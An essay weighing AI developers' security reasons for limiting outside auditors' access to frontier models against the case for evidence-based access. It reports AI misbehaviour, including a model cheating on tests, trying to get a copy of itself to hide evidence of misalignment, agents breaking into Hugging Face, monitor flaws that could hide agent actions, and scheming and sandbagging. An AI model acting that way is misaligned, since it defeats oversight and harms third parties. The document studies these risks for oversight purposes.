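# Restricting outside auditors' and researchers' access to confined AI systems on security grounds

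## What outside access is and what counts as a security ground

Outside access is permission for people not employed by an AI developer to examine its models. The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves who gets access, to what, and for how long, and when they refuse, they often cite security. People disagree about whether security is a good enough reason when nobody can name an outsider who abused such access. Part of the dispute is only about what the words mean, since "access" can mean anything from using a chat window to working in the developer's office, and a "security" concern can be anything from theft of a model to loss of a commercial lead.

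The models in question are frontier models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model at the cutting edge of capability. It is typically a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, while the rest keep them on servers they control and let customers use the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

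A confined AI system is a model whose developer limits both who can reach it and which files, tools and networks it can use while it works. The first limit has failed if a thief copies the weights, and the second has failed if the model attacks a computer outside its test.

Outside evaluators are the auditors, researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) who examine a model without working for its developer. Some work for government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. Others work for non-profits, such as METR, which measures how substantial a task a model can carry out on its own, or SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. Some work for companies, such as Irregular, which tests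 hacking ability, or the consultancy Accenture. The rest are academics and independent specialists. Many outside evaluators work remotely for a few days or weeks. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's premises and systems for weeks or months, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow in September 2026.

### The ladder of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Placed one after the other, the first two form a scale of eight levels. The order is partly a convenience, because a developer can share its incident records without giving access to the model's weights.

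The lowest level of access is to the public product, which an evaluator examines after release, as any customer would. Safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, usage limits can prevent the evaluator from running enough trials for a statistically sound result, and the public is already exposed to any danger the evaluator finds. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs without seeing the model's internals. If evaluators get this access before release, with the safeguards on, they can test whether the safeguards customers will meet hold up under determined attack, while the developer can still act on the results.

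A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. Evaluators can find out which by testing it with the safeguards off. The developer supplies a version without the refusal training (a "helpful-only" model) and disables the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests and replies. The evaluator can then estimate the upper limit of the model's ability, which matters because an attacker may later find a way around the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers in cybersecurity and biosafety worked on its models both with and without mitigations. By default, OpenAI gives testers shallower access, to models that are public or nearly ready for release.

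Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text can reveal how a model reached a result or whether it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). METR (2026) had access to this text, and to a version of the model without guardrails, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs and forbidden shortcuts so often that its score lost most of its meaning. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

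Reasoning text may become less useful over time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Either it detected tests less often or it wrote down less of what it detected. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, says that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models.

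A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Unreleased checkpoints let an evaluator see when a behaviour appeared and what preceded it. They can also include models that a company's staff use before customers do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Testing only public products could hardly have supported that conclusion.

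White-box access lets an evaluator work directly with a model's weights, its activations (the internal signals that an input sets off) and its gradients, which indicate how a change in each weight would change the output. Black-box testing can cover only a small sample of the possible inputs, so a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some rare trigger sets off, can go undetected through thousands of tests. An evaluator with white-box access can search for a representation of lying without first catching the model in a lie, or briefly retrain the model to find out whether a suppressed ability returns. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include, for instance, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

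Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model. By November that was changing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi described an agreement for the firm Goodfire to place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals. Evaluators can run many white-box tools through an API or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

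Training data and code show where a behaviour came from. An evaluator who knows how much of the data concerned virology, for example, can predict what the model may have learned and choose tests accordingly. The code can show what the developer rewarded during training.

The highest level of access is to staff and internal records, including incident reports, monitoring systems, and transcripts of the developer's own red-teaming. This access lets evaluators learn what a model did outside staged tests. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR added that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether later models are simply getting better at evading the monitors. Records alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that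 a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors primarily need people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists staff and records, along with source code and training data, among the things OpenAI said in November 2026 that it would open to assessors as each evaluation required.

The value of a level of access also depends on how long evaluators have it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a standard adopted by several evaluators states that 20 or more are often necessary.

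### Five security grounds

A security ground is a stated reason for limiting access based on the risk of theft, leakage, escape or dangerous use. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk, including model theft, credential compromise and accidental exposure, but most of these describe how things go wrong. When judging a refusal, it is more useful to ask what would be lost and who would be hurt. Classifying security grounds by those questions gives five.

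Theft of weights is probably the gravest risk, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and the thief can remove the safeguards. The risk is greatest where an arrangement gives an evaluator access to the weights or to signals close to them. Someone who only exchanges text with a model on the developer's servers cannot copy the weights, but weaker forms of theft remain possible, such as distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs) and inferring details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and architecture. Distillation does not depend on outside evaluation, however. According to Hurel and colleagues, when OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models, it was complaining about mass querying of its API.

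Dangerous knowledge can leak even if nobody copies the model. Evaluators who work with the safeguards off collect dangerous answers, and those who attack the safeguards collect attacks that work. If they store this material badly, a criminal could obtain and use it. A malicious evaluator could also use the helpful-only version directly, for instance to plan a cyberattack.

Another security ground is the risk that a model will escape from a test environment or do damage through it. Tests of hacking ability give a model tools and targets, often with lowered safeguards, and may run on the evaluator's computers. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the test configurations and controls in combination with the models' growing abilities.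 This ground applies even when evaluators are honest, because they can still build a test environment that fails to contain a model.

State secrecy protects a government's interests. The government may not want a foreign intelligence service to learn what a model can do in weapons design, or a test may depend on classified facts that the government holds and the developer may not. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member developers' practices, recommends outside assessors for classified areas because developers may lack the data or expertise. If a developer cites state secrecy to keep evaluators out, it is fair to ask which government wants them excluded.

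Loss of trade secrets is a commercial ground for restricting access. If a rival learns how a company cleans its data or organises its training runs, the company loses part of its lead and its owners lose money, but nobody else is in more danger. The loss is still real. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which argues for audits with deep access to non-public information, accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. But commercial losses call for different remedies from security losses, because a confidentiality agreement and a claim for damages can partly make up for lost profit but cannot recall a stolen model.

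The commercial ground nevertheless appears in the same lists as the others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which let OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The grounds get mixed partly because one object can fall under two of them. Weights are dangerous in the wrong hands and are also valuable property, and the Frontier Model Forum classes them, with training data, as intellectual property. Another reason is that knowledge of training methods might help a hostile state build a comparable model. That would be a security argument, but to make it the developer has to show who could build what with the information, not just that the information is proprietary.

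Some of the measures developers have discussed are plainly aimed at competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and that one idea was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. It also cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Restricting access to protect trade secrets can therefore withhold as much safety information as restricting it to prevent theft.

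### Three kinds of evidence

A developer can support a security ground with documented misuse, a recorded case in which someone with access stole, leaked or harmfully used what they received. It can also cite an accident in an outsider's test environment. Or it can argue from first principles, based on how the technology works and what an attacker would want, without citing a case.

Misuse is a reason to be careful about whom to admit and how closely to watch them, while an accident is a reason to rebuild the test environment. An argument from first principles can apply to every evaluator at once, but it depends on estimates of likelihood and harm that have not yet been checked against any record. Laboratory demonstrations, such as inferring a model's size from its output probabilities, strengthen such an argument by showing that a step is possible, but they do not show whether any evaluator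 would take it.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame inadequate protections. If one of the approved recipients posted the file, it was also misuse. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 are more clearly accidents. Much of the rest is argument rather than documented cases. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluators.

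### A refusal, and the default rule

In a hypothetical case, a team of six from an outside evaluation group asks a developer to let it examine an unreleased checkpoint of a model still in training. The developer refuses on the ground that the weights could be stolen. It supports this with an argument from first principles and cannot name an incident involving these six people or any other outside evaluator. The refusal prevents the team from learning whatever the checkpoint would have revealed. The strength of the theft argument depends a good deal on whether the team would work through an API or with the files themselves, which nobody has settled yet.

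As a private owner, a developer may refuse outsiders access to its system unless a law, a contract or a court order obliges it to let them in, and it need not give a reason. Outside evaluation developed on this voluntary basis. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undertake assessments that no law requires, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes even its agreements with government institutes as voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

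One exception to the default is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access. But such a commitment overrides the default only within its terms, which can be narrow. METR let each company in its *Frontier Risk Report* pilot withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the published report, and readers cannot tell whether another joined and withdrew.

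## The case for restricting access before any misuse has occurred

On the precautionary view, a developer may limit outside access because of what could go wrong, without having to identify an evaluator who has stolen or leaked something. Developers tend to state this as policy in a sentence or two. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled".

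In its 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it, and that developers should then provide "only the minimum information necessary". An assessor who checks a developer's own tests may need the test documents and a model to rerun them on, while one who brings new methods usually needs more time with the model. Even for new methods, the Forum suggests, a representative version of the model and the existing documentation may be enough. The Forum does not argue for excluding assessors, but it adds that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

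Most of the reasoning for restricting access before any misuse comes from security research. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of AI companies, about how someone might steal model weights and how to prevent it. The study covered theft in general, but a developer can base a case against admitting evaluators largely on its findings.

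### A loss nobody can reverse

Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. After the theft, the developer cannot monitor the copy, restore its safeguards or switch it off.

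A developer that wrongly refuses an evaluation team can admit it the next month, but a developer that wrongly admits a team and loses the model's weights through it cannot undo the loss. It can therefore be reasonable to risk wrongly refusing a team, even when that is the more likely mistake.

The best reply is that refusing access can also cause a permanent loss. By next month, the checkpoint that the team asked to see may be obsolete, and the developer may have released the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the behaviour arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, so it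 has an interest in this conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum takes nearly the opposite position, that open-ended assessments are most valuable on models that are nearly ready for release or already in use. The reply still succeeds on this point, because if Apollo is right about even some incidents, refusal does more than delay the work, and either granting or refusing access may cause a permanent loss.

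A weaker reply is that a stolen model loses value as published models catch up. RAND itself notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody gains anything by guarding particular copies. If published models match the stolen one a year later, the thief's lead lasts only a year, but that is ample time to mount cyberattacks.

### More people, more ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used against real organisations. Attackers can exploit software flaws or stolen passwords, bribe or extort people, plant a job candidate, or go through a vendor that holds the information. A $180 USB cable can give them full remote control of a device. Each person with access is therefore someone an attacker can bribe or deceive, and that person's laptop and office network can be broken into. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be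 secure unless the developer cuts the number of authorised people to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Evaluators add to these numbers, and many are small non-profits. The attackers include states, which have breached US intelligence agencies and large technology companies. A state that finds a developer too well defended might instead steal the login credentials of an evaluator's staff. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials, and access left open after an evaluation, as problems that make every other risk worse. An evaluator that works for several developers is an especially good target. METR examined the internal models of four companies for a single report, so a break-in at METR could in principle have exposed something about all four.

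But the developer is not safe against such attackers either. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the highest of its five security levels, at which a system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. An evaluator adds to the danger only by offering an easier route to the same weights. If the evaluator's team works on the developer's machines, through an interface that never releases the weights, a spy who breaks into the evaluator's office will not find them there. RAND says that such restricted interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. This reply works for access on those terms, but not when evaluators hold live credentials, or keep dangerous outputs and working attacks on their own systems.

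RAND also treats some outsiders as protection. It calls for mandatory external reviews from its second security level up, and from the third for an elite external team that attacks the developer's defences with access to design and code. Those testers look for holes in the security system rather than dangerous behaviour in the model, so the argument for giving them access only partly applies to outsiders who study the model. Still, a developer that follows RAND's advice cannot regard every outsider with deep access as only a risk.

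### What a clean record can show

The absence of known misuse offers little reassurance, because few outsiders have had deep access for long and a theft may well have gone unnoticed. White-box access to closed models, for example, was still untried at the start of 2026. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger based only on detected attacks will therefore be too low.

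A short record without thefts proves little. If an event never happens in a number of trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its rate is below three divided by that number. Suppose that outside teams have completed 20 team-years of deep access without a theft (an invented figure). That record would be compatible with a chance of theft of up to roughly 15% (3/20) per team each year. This assumes that somebody would have detected every theft, which is optimistic.

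The precautionary argument is strongest where the first documented misuse could be a theft that the developer cannot reverse. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the errors that outside reviewers find in arguments that a model is safe. A developer could make the same error by treating a lack of documented misuse as evidence that evaluators are safe.

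The Forum's list of errors also includes circular arguments, whose conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody has validated. A short record cannot show whether the danger is small or large, so the developer must base its estimate on something else. Refusing access also keeps the record short. If outsiders need a record of handling deep access safely before they can have it, they will never get it unless the developer starts with shallower access and extends it.

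### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The six evaluators who asked to examine an unreleased checkpoint now ask for a year's access. Granting it would raise the chance that someone steals the weights that year from 2% to 2.5%. A theft would cost everyone affected, including the developer, a total of $100 billion. The evaluators have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that the developer would have missed, and repairing that flaw early would prevent $2 billion of harm.

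The developer should admit the team if the expected benefit exceeds the expected added loss:

chance of finding a flaw × harm prevented > added chance of theft × loss from theft

The left side is 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million. The right side is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million. Refusing access is better by $300 million, although nobody has recorded a theft by an evaluator.

| Input | Invented value | Value that reverses the decision |
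|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of theft | 0.5 percentage points | Below 0.2 points |
| Loss from a theft | $100 billion | Below $40 billion |
| Chance of finding a serious flaw | 10% | Above 25% |
| Harm prevented by early repair | $2 billion | Above $5 billion |

Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, any one of them would have to change by a factor of 2.5 to reverse the result. The original 2% chance of theft doesn't matter, since a rise from 10% to 10.5% would give the same answer. Evidence that frontier models are at high risk of theft therefore does not by itself count against admitting evaluators.

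In practice the decision probably depends most on the added chance of theft, because it is hard to measure and easy to change. Careful estimates might range from 0.05 points to a full point, and by the rule above it would take about 1,500 team-years without a theft to show that the figure is below 0.2 points. But the developer can lower it by changing how the team works. If secure machines and a restricted interface cut it to 0.05 points, the expected added loss falls to $50 million and admitting the team is better by $150 million.

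The value of an early finding is also uncertain, but there is some evidence. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. One pilot cannot establish a rate, and nobody has estimated the value of finding these flaws. But two people found them in three weeks, which suggests that 10% a year may be too low for a team of six.

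Some findings would also make theft less likely. Suppose the team has an even chance of finding a security hole whose repair would cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. On average, that lowers the chance by half a point, which is as much as the team's presence raised it. The two effects cancel whether a theft would cost $100 billion or $100 trillion, so the $200 million from other flaws makes access worthwhile. A large and permanent loss is a reason to refuse access only if evaluators, on balance, make theft more likely.

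### Insiders, rivals and published findings

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious threat, and embedded evaluators become insiders. The concern is greater for knowledge than for weights, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes and a developer can watch for a transfer of that size. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems fit into a few sentences. A visitor could pick one up from a conversation or a visible screen. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. They say the risk generally grows with every employee or contractor who works with an insight.

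A stolen method is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But it can stay useful for longer, since it may improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rival firms. An evaluator who has seen two companies' training methods cannot forget one while advising the other, and may reveal something unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of broad improvements usually harms the company that made them, while the effect on society is highly contested. The fear therefore supports a security restriction only where a method would lower the barriers to dangerous weapons or is likely to reach a hostile state. Otherwise the loss is commercial. Employees who change jobs carry the same knowledge, and limits on whom an evaluator may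 work for next can address the problem.

Publication creates a different danger, because a report that explains how to evade a monitoring system is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the system. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed information about safeguards could help people exploit them. OpenAI has used contracts that require assessors to get written approval before publishing and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Since this danger depends on what evaluators publish and when, the developer can ask them to wait for the fix and has no reason on this ground to deny them access. A right of approval may also let a company suppress embarrassing findings, which is a reason to limit that right.

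### How far the argument reaches

If any increase in the chance of an irreversible loss justified refusing evaluators access, it would justify far more. Developers would have to stop hiring, since each new engineer is another possible route to theft, and stop selling API access, since customers can use it to try to distil the model. They could not even keep the weights, because RAND found no way to protect them fully. Treating the loss as infinite does not solve this problem, because any added chance of theft would then outweigh every finite benefit, including those of building the model. If an undiscovered flaw could also cause an infinite loss, the comparison would give no answer.

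This objection defeats the absolute version of the precautionary argument, but not the version in the worked example, which allows access when the expected benefit exceeds the expected added loss. Developers do limit their restrictions in practice. In 2023, OpenAI listed source code among the things it was keeping under control, but by November 2026 it had agreed to open that code to some assessors, ITPro reported.

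The comparison with employees and contractors is more damaging to the case for refusal. Suppose, in the invented example, that 600 employees already work with the weights and account for the whole 2% yearly chance of theft. Six evaluators, each as risky as an employee, would add 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.2 points at which refusal becomes the better choice. Refusal is therefore better only if each evaluator is more than ten times as risky as an employee.

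A developer may have reasons to think outside evaluators are riskier than its staff. It has had years to get to know its staff, it manages their devices, and it can dismiss them. But a developer can supervise visitors as well. CNA reports that during the pilot at OpenAI, the company had the two researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". Someone who works under those rules is probably less of a risk than an employee who takes a laptop home. The comparison with employees therefore holds unless the developer can give a reason, beyond their being outsiders, why these evaluators are so much more dangerous than the people it already trusts.

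The last objection is that the developer makes the estimate and has its own reasons to refuse access. Refusing spares it criticism, delay and the loss of trade secrets, whatever happens to the weights. It might also bear a fifth of the loss from a theft, because the model is its property, but only a twentieth of the harm from an undiscovered flaw, because most of that harm falls on other people. In the worked example, its own expected losses would then be $100 million from admitting the team and $10 million from refusing, a ratio of ten to one, compared with five to two for society as a whole. Even an honest developer would refuse too often if it considered only its own losses. Lawsuits narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the Hugging Face incident.

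The objection succeeds here because a conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the developer's estimate settle the matter alone. RAND similarly says that purely internal security planning causes difficulties when a company's responsibilities extend beyond its own finances. The conflict does not prove the estimate wrong, and evaluators have one too, since OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors. Refusing access also makes the developer's other claims harder to check. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon find it hard to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

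## The case for requiring evidence before access is restricted

Critics of precautionary restrictions put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that calls a model safe enough to release or use internally is asking other people to accept a risk, and it holds nearly all the evidence about that risk. On this view, outsiders should be able to check serious safety claims by default, and a developer that wants to keep them out must show a specific danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* similarly argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

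Requiring evidence could mean that a developer may not restrict access until it can prove that an outsider has stolen, leaked or harmfully used something. It could also mean, less strictly, that the developer must describe the danger specifically enough for someone else to check. That description can be a forecast, so the developer could meet the weaker requirement without citing any past incident.

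### From account bans to employee-level access

In March 2024 more than 200 AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google to let outsiders test their systems. The signatories included the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and the AI ethics researcher Deb Raji, according to ReadWrite. They complained that company rules against abuse also caught people looking for flaws, and that researchers held back because they feared account bans or legal action. The letter and its accompanying policy proposal asked for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules, and for a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without a direct way to report flaws, researchers could influence a company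 only by embarrassing it in public.

Later that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their own letter, reprinted in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*. They wrote that the companies had substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but no obligation to share any of it with civil society. They did not trust all the companies to share it voluntarily.

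The Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker reported that many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 agreed that outside evaluators still needed safe harbours, which would give them more legal and technical protection.

By September 2026 evaluators were asking for much more than protection from bans. Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. Six days later a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October more than 200 researchers had signed it, according to Reuters. Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Several others run organisations that evaluate models.

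### What the evaluators ask for

One of the letter's five conditions is that each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. The others concern access, findings, retaliation and independence.

| Subject | What the 2026 letter asks for | Limit it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same relevant systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk work, and private conversations with staff | Protection of sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties |
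| Findings | Editorial control, publication of findings and evidence, and unfiltered contact with the company's board | Time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering results | The evaluator's methods must be reasonable |
| Independence | No ownership or governance by an AI company, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings | Evaluators may have other conflicts of interest if they disclose and mitigate them |

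In the letter, security is a reason to redact a report but not to deny access. This goes further than asking developers to explain their refusals, but in effect it only requires them to give evaluators the same access as comparable, highly privileged employees. A developer that lets almost none of its senior risk staff handle the weights could therefore withhold the weights from evaluators too. The letter leaves open what should happen when a developer has good grounds to think a particular team of evaluators is riskier than its staff.

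The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, as an example of terms the industry should standardise and enforce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile reading of the standard, quotes several of its clauses. The company under evaluation must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist that evaluators complete and publish asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor.

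AEF-1 is a voluntary standard adopted by evaluators, so it cannot compel a developer to grant anything. It can still expose restrictions that fall short of a refusal, such as the four business days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A rule requiring reasons only for refusals would not have applied, because OpenAI had not refused access. Because SecureBio published the checklist, readers could see how far its time with the model fell short of the amount the standard describes as often necessary.

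### Why a refusal needs a reason

The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets each developer decide whether to allow an assessment that might embarrass it. A developer's incentives can distort what it knows as well as what it tells others. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that developers study training mainly to fix problems with capability and usability. If a model conceals its bad behaviour well enough, no customer complains, and a rushed team has no product reason to look for it.

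Even a developer that looked thoroughly would have trouble convincing anyone. As Apollo Research observes, the evidence for a claim about training consists of private records the developer cannot publish. An independent evaluator could read those records and report only the conclusion. Confidentiality is therefore partly a reason to admit evaluators, since without them the public has to take the developer's word.

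The suspicion that developers sometimes cite security to hide other reasons for refusing access is harder to assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 100 requests for deep access. Twenty carry a serious security risk, and another ten would reveal something embarrassing. The developer refuses all thirty "for security reasons". Outsiders cannot tell which ten refusals were pretexts, and the developer gets no credit for the twenty honest ones. If it had to explain what it might lose in each case and how, it could do so truthfully for the twenty, but for each of the ten it would have to invent a specific falsehood, which a reviewer may catch.

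Nobody has shown how often developers use security as a pretext for refusing access, if they do so at all. The letter of September 2026 gives no example, and neither does Reuters' account of the negotiations that followed. Reuters does report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

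A developer may unintentionally give outsiders incomplete records, and they may notice only after they have had a good deal of access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. If OpenAI had refused the later visits on security grounds without explaining why, the investigators would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

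### What the final checkpoint can conceal

Apollo Research argues that giving outsiders access only to the finished model can be too late. Its argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while concealing its intentions or abilities. Apollo uses the term only for models whose goals stay fairly stable across tasks.

Testers can find good evidence that a finished model is scheming unless it is both competently covert and obscure in its reasoning. A competently covert model avoids flagrant misbehaviour while its developer can effectively oversee its actions. A model's reasoning is obscure if nobody can work out from it what the model would do in other circumstances. A model may meet neither condition early in training and both by the end, so its tendency to seek power, or to behave well only because training rewards it, might be detectable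 for a while and then become hidden.

A developer can make a model's reasoning look harmless without meaning to. Suppose its staff notice alarming text in the reasoning and respond by training the model on examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but Apollo Research argues that after enough rounds, the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. An evaluator who sees only the finished model will find nothing wrong with the text. To learn how it came to look that way, the evaluator needs the record of what the staff saw and changed.

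The finished version is even harder to judge if the model can tell when it is being tested. O’Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond to a test, and may underperform or appear more cooperative than they are. Some evaluators also object to late testing because staff may have been using a model internally for some time before outsiders test it, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

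Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments. But the case for access to early checkpoints doesn't depend on scheming being likely. If those checkpoints could contain evidence that the last one lacks, access to the last one is no substitute, and a developer that offers it instead still has to explain why it is withholding the others.

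The risk of weight theft is a poor reason to deny evaluators API access to a checkpoint, because an API protects early versions as well as it protects the final one. The risk of distillation is a better reason, since Apollo concedes that evaluators may need to read large amounts of raw reasoning. Developers have a stronger case still for withholding training data and methods, since an evaluator cannot unlearn them. Delay is a weak reason at every level of access, because evaluators can examine a training run while it is still going on, and Apollo therefore does not expect them to hold up a release.

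### Researchers without a contract

Embedded teams can negotiate for access. Transluce, for example, can ask for more during its pilot at OpenAI, and has committed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publishing which requests the company declined. An academic with an ordinary account has no such agreement and is bound by the same terms of service as any other customer. She may not learn what those terms forbid until the company closes her account. Legal action is also a plausible threat. ReadWrite notes that OpenAI described the New York Times' attempts to probe ChatGPT for copyright problems as "hacking", which is the language of computer-crime law.

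The security argument for restricting these researchers is mostly weak, because they study a product that criminals can also use. Still, someone with ordinary access can evidently do some damage. At the workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data and others that stole parts of a production language model. But companies also learn about such weaknesses from researchers who attempt these attacks.

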